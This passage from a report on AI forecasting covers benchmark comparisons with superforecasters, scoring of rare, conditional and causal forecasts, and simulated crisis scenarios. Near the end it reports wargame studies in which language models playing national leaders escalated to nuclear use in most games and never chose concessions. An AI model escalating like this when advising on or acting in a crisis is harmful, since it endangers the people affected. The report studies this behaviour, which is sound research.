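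Only the tests of search and recalibration compare a system with and without the step. The figures for winners come from an autumn 2025 survey of 39 developers, and those who calculated base rates may also have been more careful in other ways. Metaculus repeated the survey in spring 2026, covering 48 competing bots. Of the 33 features it tested, four were statistically significant at the 5% level. One or two would be expected to reach that level by chance, and none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Developers in that survey also disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

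Combining forecasts helps only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored 4.5 points per question below a team of human professionals, while teams of two to ten bots came within about 2 points. Larger teams did worse because each extra bot was weaker than the ones before. An assistant probably needs only a handful of strong, varied forecasts, and adding a model that makes different mistakes is better than running the same model again. The developer of the best open-source bot in autumn 2025 included xAI's Grok for that reason.

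Basic reliability matters as much as any of this. That same bot lost 80 points on one question by confusing units, as much as a good scaffold adds over 7 to 16 questions. Two-thirds of the winners in autumn 2025 reviewed their bots' output by hand, and several caught unit or date errors that way. An organisation could review its assistant's forecasts by hand each month, starting with those that turned out worst.

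These lessons come from public questions with public answers. Metaculus found no study that tested forecasting systems on an organisation's own questions with access to its private documents, though a ministry or an AI company would often want to use them that way.

### How the best systems compare with people

The fairest current comparison between bots and professional forecasters comes from FutureEval, the tournament series that supplied much of this evidence. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus selected the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection, and then combined each group's forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss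 one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers.

The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead to a 2.37-point deficit. They did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

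That gap is small. Under the score formula, if the professionals gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, a bot team 0.26 points behind would have given it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is equivalent to the bots giving it 49%. The spring interval makes a gap of more than about 5 points unlikely, though a smaller one could still exist.

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring. Individual rankings are noisier than team scores, but they matter to a user who has one assistant rather than a team of ten. Including weak bots also lowers a team's score. A team of all 274 bots in the summer finished 12 points behind the professionals.

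The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and machines and has about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In July Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. That Cup ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and it was the first one an AI had won.

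One Cup is a small sample, though, and luck plays a large part. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and a bot that had done well in the spring had dropped to 40th. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Still, the result and FutureEval together make it hard to argue that the best people are clearly ahead.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from databases, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

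100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford reports forecasting scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Under the assumption of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market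 questions a better test of judgment than database questions, many of which reward looking up data and calculating base rates.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days with *Not So Fast* (July 2026), which objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The two groups have never faced the same questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The company also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss a question do better.

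The age of the human forecasts is a serious problem for ForecastBench, and the institute admits in its announcement that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The objection about working alone is weaker than it sounds, because ForecastBench uses the median of 39 superforecasters, and a median usually beats most of the individual forecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update made the opposite complaint, that a single AI system had to compete with a crowd. FutureEval largely avoids both problems, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season and can talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer 2026 results have superseded it.

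The company's other main objection, that a system could score well on ForecastBench by repeating market prices, is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the market price, using 423,396 forecasts. Of these entrants, 442 did worse than the market price, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the lucky results expected from 527 tests. On market questions, an entrant that repeated the price it was shown would score about 70.9 on the index. In August 2026, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6, but three-quarters of leaderboard entries were at or below 70.9.

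This finding supports the case for human forecasters less than Good Judgment's argument suggests. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Some of the similarity between human and AI scores may come from this shared starting point. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each result would have been statistically significant if tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

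ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. An entrant could therefore improve on the price it was given and still be less accurate than the later one.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI forecasts add information to market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost nothing to the price. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. Flahavan, however, reports that combining Bridgewater's system with the market price beat the market price alone, even though the system did worse than the market on its own. Both results can be true if a good scaffold finds information that an ordinary model misses.

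Good Judgment offers further, though thin, evidence that people can beat markets. In September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut in American interest rates at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut came, but the higher forecast improved the Brier score, where lower is better, by less than 0.01 on that question. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters led whichever way it went. However, the races were all on one day and a national swing affects them all, so they are not 16 separate tests. Neither comparison shows how the best AI systems would have done on those races.

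The Forecasting Research Institute is more cautious than its headline. It says in its announcement that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute explained that scaffolded systems should be compared with the market price on the due date because they have tools. It designed the market score so that entrants rank above the market only if they outperform it.

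The institute also promised new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. In October Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, the case for parity between AI and human forecasters on short-term public questions depends mainly on FutureEval, where the human forecasts are new and the remaining gap is too small to measure.

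The scale of the ForecastBench index also changes over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because scores are rescaled according to how hard the whole pool of questions is. Comparing two entrants on the same day is therefore safer than comparing one entrant on two dates.

Whether an assistant can forecast without copying matters most in a crisis that no market covers, such as an unexplained illness in one province. ForecastBench runs its own simple models, which do no research, with and without the market price. On market questions, they score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely above guessing. Research should make up much of that difference, but ForecastBench doesn't make this comparison for the systems that other teams submit. A ministry could do so by blocking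 forecasting sites and prediction markets in half of its assistant's runs on the same questions, then comparing the scores after a few months.

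## Testing forecasts on rare, new and long-range events

A ministry that scores its assistant this way mostly learns how well it answers ordinary questions, because catastrophes are rare and mistakes about rare events barely change a Brier score. Suppose the true chance that a dam will fail this year is 3%, and the assistant's forecast is 0.5%. Its expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (0.03 − 0.005)², or 0.000625. If its forecast is 60% for an event with a true chance of 50%, the difference is 0.01, sixteen times as much. Yet few decisions depend on whether a probability is 50% or 60%, while underestimating the risk of dam failure could leave the town below without an evacuation plan.

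If a dam has a 3% chance of failing each year, a forecast of 0.5% will score better than the correct forecast of 3% in the roughly 97 years out of 100 when the dam holds. An assistant can therefore have an excellent average score while underestimating the probability of every disaster its users ask about.

The log score, the kind that Metaculus uses to compare forecasters, partly fixes this, because near-certainty costs a lot when it turns out to be wrong. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty for the error is

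q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

| Error | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0.5% when the truth is 3% | 0.000625 | 0.029 |
| Says 60% when the truth is 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The log score penalizes the dam error more, but only by about 40%. Neither score includes the number of people living below the dam, but that number matters later, when someone has to set the probability at which to act.

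A better formula can't make up for a lack of events, however. If 20 dams each have a 3% chance of failing in a year, there is a 54% chance that none of them does, so the ministry would learn little from a year without failures. With 100 dams, the chance of no failures is 5% if the true rate is 3% and 61% if it is 0.5%, so a year without failures would be real evidence for the lower rate. This works only if the dams fail independently, and a hundred dams on one river in one flood are close to a single test. Nobody has a hundred nuclear crises to score, so testers have to use more common but related events, such as border clashes, and hope that skill at forecasting those carries over.

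### Asking for a range

Testers can also ask for a range instead of a yes or no. An assistant might give a 10% chance of fewer than 200 measles cases next month, a 50% chance of fewer than 600 and a 90% chance of fewer than 2,000. Testers usually score such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will there be more than x cases?" over every possible x. If the assistant had said 2 million instead of 2,000, its answer to "will there be more than 300 cases?" might be the same, but its CRPS would be far worse.

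*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) used this score to test up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. One test covered 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962. The models saw the first 12 weeks of each season and forecast the rest. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The reversal did not appear when the researchers scored the same task with a single yes-or-no threshold.

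The capable models detected the growth in cases and extended it, so the top of their range was far above the outcome once the outbreak peaked. The bottom of their range hardly moved. The same pattern appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in simulated series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, which suggests that the cause is accelerating growth that suddenly stops. In one extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6's central estimates for prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s were about seven million times too high. Its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its forecast still followed the trend.

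This is the opposite of the mistake British ministers made in February 2020, and some health officials might prefer it. The capable models' high forecasts were closer in severe measles seasons but scored worse in the many mild ones. The models also worked mostly from unlabelled numbers and did no research. Adding one sentence saying that the figures described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models tested, but naming the country and currency crisis did not help with hyperinflation. A ministry that chose its assistant by its scores on yes-or-no questions could still be misled. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

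### Checks that need no outcome

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for sets of probabilities that cannot all be right. One model gave a stock's return a 40.00% chance of falling in one range, a 38.33% chance of falling in the next, and an 81.67% chance of falling in either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone betting at those odds could bet on each range separately, bet against the combined range, and make money whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed profit per unit staked measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

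Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2% to 20%, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Models were less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days, or when a news headline was added, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. This is discouraging for crisis work, where questions are linked and most incoming detail is irrelevant.

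An official can run a simple version of the check. If an assistant gives a 0.5% chance of a disaster this year but 0.3% for each quarter, its forecasts are inconsistent, because the four quarters imply about 1.2% for the year. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A forecaster who gives 0.1% for each quarter and 0.4% for the year is also consistent, even if the true chance for the year is 3%.

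When a disaster may be decades away, forecasters can look for precursor questions, whose answers will come sooner and would change their estimate of the risk. Suppose they put the risk at 3% and the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 20%. If the sign would raise their estimate to 11% and its absence would lower it to 1%, the question is well worth tracking. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed questions like this from structured interviews with experts about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The average one due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This measure was based on conditional forecasts by eight superforecasters, so it shows how much those eight people expected to learn. An AI system could propose and rate thousands of precursor questions, provided it can reason properly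 about conditional probabilities.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

Suppose a policymaker is deciding whether to back a law that would pause the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. The policymaker is worried about an AI disaster that does more than $1 billion of damage. A plain forecast, P(disaster), gives the overall chance of the disaster. A conditional forecast, P(disaster | pause), gives its chance in cases where the pause becomes law. The policymaker needs a causal forecast, P(disaster | do(pause)), which gives its chance if someone brought about the pause and left everything that came before unchanged.

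FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that Claude Opus 5, given the conditional questions, put the chance of disaster at 62% with a pause and 8% without one. Its reasoning was that Congress would pass a pause that quickly only after a violent shock, and that the shock would probably involve the damage. It put the chance of a pause at 1.5% for the same reason. A hurried reader would wrongly conclude from the first two figures that a pause makes disaster nearly eight times as likely.

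The invented figures below roughly reproduce all three of the model's forecasts, even though the pause makes disaster less likely in both rows:

| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a pause | Disaster with a pause | Disaster without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2% | 70% | 66% | 75% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.1% | 5% | 8% |

With these figures, 93% of pauses follow a shock, which is why the conditional forecast is 62%. To find the effect of the pause itself, the policymaker should weight the rows by the overall probability of a shock. The risk is then 2% × 66% + 98% × 5% = 6.2% with a pause and 9.3% without. The pause cuts the risk by a third, although the conditional forecasts seem to show that it raises the risk.

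One remedy is to add conditions, in this case by asking for separate forecasts with and without a shock. Specialists suggested this to Alexander, who notes that ten yes-or-no variables would need 1,024 combinations, an absurd number for people to forecast but feasible for AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. The variables also need to be chosen carefully. For example, if an assistant held fixed the number of advanced systems trained after the vote, its forecasts would leave out the main way a pause could help.

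FutureSearch's product instead has the forecaster imagine advising in the room just before the decision, and let everyone else react realistically to each option. The company says the method needs a single decision-maker who supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants fit these conditions but legislation doesn't, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the pause example. Its evidence for the method is that the forecaster's reasoning reads like a good adviser's, which is weaker evidence than a score.

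Conditional forecasts are more clearly useful when a forecast changes its own outcome. Suppose a ministry acts on any outbreak forecast of 10% or more, and acting cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. If the assistant forecasts 40%, the ministry acts and the true chance becomes 5%, but if it forecasts 5%, the ministry does nothing and the true chance is 40%. No single number is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) offers a solution, which here is to forecast "5% if you act, 40% if you don't". This works if the forecast affects the outbreak only through the ministry's action, and nothing else influences both.

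According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea. In November 2026, the experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. He gives no figures, but the institute is working on a benchmark.

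### Replaying the same game

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one branch happens. If Congress never passes the pause, nobody can check the 62% forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players run a game to turn 60. The forecaster then gets a report with maps and about 300 lines of text, and answers questions such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then runs to the end, which shows whether the forecaster was right.

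For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game and change one thing, such as switching a civilisation to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They then let the copy run. The original game and the copy both have an outcome, so the researchers can score a forecast for each.

For all nine models in a pilot, and for both changes, telling the model about the change moved its forecasts slightly closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. In a small control with Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition barely changed the Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without it), but the real switch to a republic worsened it to 0.360. The model was clearly reacting to the content of the condition, but such a large loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the average gains. Lee and colleagues call these runs demonstrations.

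According to Alexander, the institute's larger aim is to measure how much accuracy falls from plain to conditional to causal forecasts. For the conditional forecasts, it needs a large collection of games in which, for example, some civilisations become republics on their own. The June 2026 release did not include such a collection. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting Freeciv, but accuracy might fall by a similar amount from one kind of question to the next.

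Replays could also test forecasts of rare events, such as the one in the dam example. Lee and colleagues propose running each position many times with different random numbers and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs. In 1,000 replays, a 3% event would happen about 30 times and a 0.5% event about 5 times. The simulated games have already revealed one such error. On questions about treasuries at the longest horizons, about half the outcomes fell below a level that they should have fallen below only 10% of the time.

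Freeciv is a limited stand-in for a real crisis, since its computer players follow fixed rules and cannot adapt as a human adversary would. Model rankings in the game agree only moderately with those on ForecastBench's database questions (a rank correlation of 0.43). There is also no useful comparison with people yet. Ten members of the public tried 24 questions, and their combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

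### Forecasts of AI progress

Policymakers weighing a pause would also want to know how fast AI will advance, and forecasters have done badly on that subject. In a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Across all four outcomes, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

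By summer 2026 forecasters had seen those results, but Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Writing in November, Alexander already counted the forecast among several failed ones that underestimated the speed of AI progress.

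Some experts told Alexander that there is no anomaly. Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and a 5% event should happen one time in twenty. The four surprises in the 2022 tournament are also weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they seem, because a single cause, faster progress in language models, could explain them all. In that case, the superforecasters' figures could imply a chance as high as 2.3% that all four would happen, compared with about 1 in 32,000 if the four had been independent.

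Forecasters have sometimes been about right on the pace of change, or have overestimated it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged the predictions "just right" overall. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found errors in both directions in the project's own scenario, which slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue but overestimated how fast its valuation would rise. The 2022 forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

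Others think that the usual methods really do fail here. Leaning towards the status quo works well when most things stay the same, but it is a poor rule for a technology that changes every few months. A simpler method might have done better, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament lost to an algorithm that just extended the current trend, although that result covers all the resolved questions and not only those on AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends are not enough and that forecasters should also reason about how hard a task fundamentally is, from facts such as the brain's use of resources and the available training data. That approach has its own misses. A well-known forecast based on the computing power of the brain underestimated the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, according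 to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Poorly defined questions also make long-range forecasts hard to test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI researchers in one survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. A year earlier, the first date had been 2060. Very few such forecasts have reached their deadlines, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters are calibrated.

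The view that there is no anomaly can explain any one of these misses, but it has more difficulty explaining why most of the large ones since 2022 have been underestimates. Respondents to a survey about 2025 underpredicted the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* says that by early March one forecast made in mid-January looked clearly too conservative. An assistant that advises on AI policy should therefore keep a separate record for AI questions. It should also show, next to its own forecast, what would happen if recent trends continued.

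### Beyond a year

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought proposes learning to forecast in stages. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write questions, forecast them and check enough answers for a model to learn directly from the results. Questions one to twelve months ahead provide fewer answers, but still enough to show which kinds of reasoning work well. Beyond a year there are too few to train on, so people have to judge the forecasts, guided by what worked at medium range. Finnveden wants those lessons in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly", because nobody can tell whether a long, opaque prompt that works over six months will still work over ten years.

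*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* found that the better forecaster it examined differed mainly in considering its own blind spots and black swans (surprising events with large effects). In the same paper, human experts found that the leading agents were weakest at judging the incentives of political and business leaders, and whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans. Both findings seem likely to matter for ten-year forecasts as well as six-month ones.

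Accuracy at medium range is weak evidence of accuracy at long range. In the measles test, the models that were best at two weeks were among the worst at twenty. In Freeciv, nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. Among human forecasters in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved was unrelated to views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so it could not show whose long-range views were right.

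Finnveden suggests testing long-range forecasting directly with a capable model trained on nothing from the last 3 years, or even the last 30 or 300. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 1996 to forecast the following decades, score its answers immediately and see which ways of reasoning worked. Developers could build such models by training on text in date order and saving copies along the way, though they would first need small trials to check that this doesn't harm performance. For the longest gaps, there may be too little old text. Developers could add text written by a modern model, but that text might reveal later events because the model was trained on them.

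### When the answers leak

Leaked answers can also distort backtesting, in which testers score a system on past events. The model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may return an old article that contains later updates. If a system's true Brier score is 0.15 but the answers to one in five questions have leaked, its measured score improves to 0.12. That gain of 0.03 is larger than the 0.02 gap between the best AI system and superforecasters on ForecastBench in the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results.

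Leaked information about later events does the most harm when testing forecasts of rare events. A model trained on text about COVID-19, for example, will seem very good at predicting a pandemic as of January 2020. The wording of a question can also leak information. A backtest question about whether the Strait of Hormuz will reopen by May reveals that it had closed.

Testers can restrict searches to sites with reliable dates. Finnveden mentions a team that did so, which shut its system out of most of the web. He points out that treating a new page as old is a more serious error than treating an old page as new, because the first may reveal the answer to the model while the second only deprives it of some evidence. Eliseev and Seleznev, in *Fake Date Tests*, look for leaks in economic forecasts by checking how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in the prompt. Consistency checks can't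 detect leaks, because a model that has memorised every outcome gives perfectly consistent answers.

The safest method is to ask only about future events, as ForecastBench does, and wait for the outcomes. This can take years for long-range questions, and the next batch from the 2022 tournament will not resolve until 2030. An organisation that wants to know by 2031 how good its assistant is at five-year forecasts needs to start saving them now, with the date and model version for each one.

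## Exploring options with simulated scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome that someone has already thought of, but a government also needs to find the outcomes nobody has asked about and see how its own choices could lead to them. Scenario planning does this by working through several futures in detail. According to *Deep Future*, a newsletter post by the developer of an AI planning tool, the method emerged in the Cold War, when the US military and the research organisation RAND were trying to understand a new strategic situation. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) recounts that the strategist Herman Kahn thought scenarios could give planners "ersatz experience" of events with no clear precedent. In a wargame, people act out a scenario by playing the governments involved, and a referee decides what each move achieves.

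Such exercises usually take a workshop, a facilitator and days of experts' time. The developer of Deep Future says an AI agent can cut the time to about 15 minutes, though the prototype is not as good as an experienced facilitator.

### How an automated tool works

Suppose in late June 2026 a foreign ministry is choosing between sending warships to escort merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz and opening talks with Iran through a mediator. In Forethought's sketch of an automated tool, an official describes the situation and one option. The tool prompts for details that could matter, such as how many warships are available, and the official can fix each detail or let it vary from run to run. The tool then researches the situation and picks the main actors, perhaps Iran's leaders, its local naval commanders, the United States and the shipping insurers. It also picks background forces,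 such as the price of oil.

A language model plays each actor and chooses its moves. Another model, the "game master", judges the combined effect of those moves, for example whether the escorts deter an attack. The simulation then moves forward, say by a week, and the actors choose again. The tool runs the scenario hundreds of times because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

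It then looks for turning points, where similar runs start to diverge. Suppose 50 of 200 runs with escorts end in open fighting. If 40 of those 50 include a collision between warships in the first week, compared with 15 of the 150 peaceful runs, the ministry could address that risk, for example by setting up a hotline between the two navies.

To compare the options, the tool replays the same opening with talks instead of escorts. If 38 of these 200 runs end in fighting, talks look safer, at 19% against 25% for escorts. But if the two options were equally risky in the simulation, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15% of the time. With 2,000 runs of each option, the same percentages would almost rule out chance. However, extra runs can't correct a referee that always overrates escorts.

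### Why the share of runs is not a probability

The 25% above is the share of runs that ended in war under a particular set of models and rules, not the probability of war. A different referee or a different set of permitted moves could change that share to 10% or 60% even if nothing in the strait had changed.

Wargame umpires settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many relied on judgment because the tables were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how often outcomes change when an AI referee judges the same move again. A player states the odds that a move will succeed, the referee turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed so that only the referee could change an outcome. Across 378 moves in nine games, judging the moves again changed 14–16% of outcomes when a model set the target freely, and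 3–6% when it started from a rulebook's figure and could adjust it.

Even a small chance of each ruling going the other way adds up over a long scenario. If a run depends on ten rulings, each with a 15% chance of going the other way, there is an 80% chance that at least one will. At 5% per ruling, the chance is 40%. Totals can hide these reversals. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only eight. An assistant should therefore record each ruling and the reason for it, and state how many rulings a conclusion depends on. One published finding from Epstein's games depended on 15. As with forecasts, consistent rulings can still be wrong.

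A simulated scenario depends as much on how well models play the actors as on how well the outcomes of their moves are judged. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of American business students who were given the same briefings and choices in four exercises, three on international tensions and one on a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. With three to six actions to choose from, picking at random would match the students 17–33% of the time. Only one group of students played each actor, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often, so the low agreement is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. But it gives no reason to think that a model can stand in for a particular government several moves into a crisis.

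Developers would have to calibrate the share of runs that end in war before using it to estimate the real chance of war. They could run the tool on many past crises and compare its results with what happened. Suppose that in each of 40 of those crises, 20–30% of runs ended in war, and war actually followed in two of the 40. A reading of 25% would then correspond to a real risk of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 17%. Even this rough conversion needs dozens of comparable crises whose outcomes the model doesn't already know. Forethought also suggests comparing scenarios about the near future with forecasts and prediction markets.

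Comparing options is less demanding, because an error that affects both options equally may cancel out. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a suitable test. Researchers make the same change, such as describing a choice as a loss, to a human experiment and a simulated one, then check whether decisions move in the same direction in both.

Simulated scenarios are mainly useful for finding possibilities that a forecaster can then assess. A ministry that only wants a probability should probably not use role-play. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that splitting the reasoning among models playing different actors gave worse forecasts of policy outcomes than giving one model all the information.

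### Models playing leaders

Researchers have mostly run these simulations to see how the models behave. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. Developers have since replaced all of the models in both studies several times.

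*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) repeated the exercise in February with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers. The game sometimes replaced a dangerous choice with a worse one to represent an accident.

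At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its appearances.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
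| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In one of the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose all-out war. In the other two, an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to all-out war.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Otherwise, models backed down only by using less force. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

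The game's rules partly explain the refusal to concede. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and gaining enough territory ended the game. Conceding therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded too. The briefings also discouraged concessions by describing one leader as worried about looking weak and the other as known for taking risks. A human player told to win might also have refused to concede.

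But the rules didn't force anyone to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about protecting an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one of them was slowly losing territory.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Twenty-one games are also too few to measure the differences between models precisely. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have misjudged how it behaves in urgent ones.

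### Models recommending an action

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests models in a situation closer to an adviser's. It contains 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country makes the decision and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

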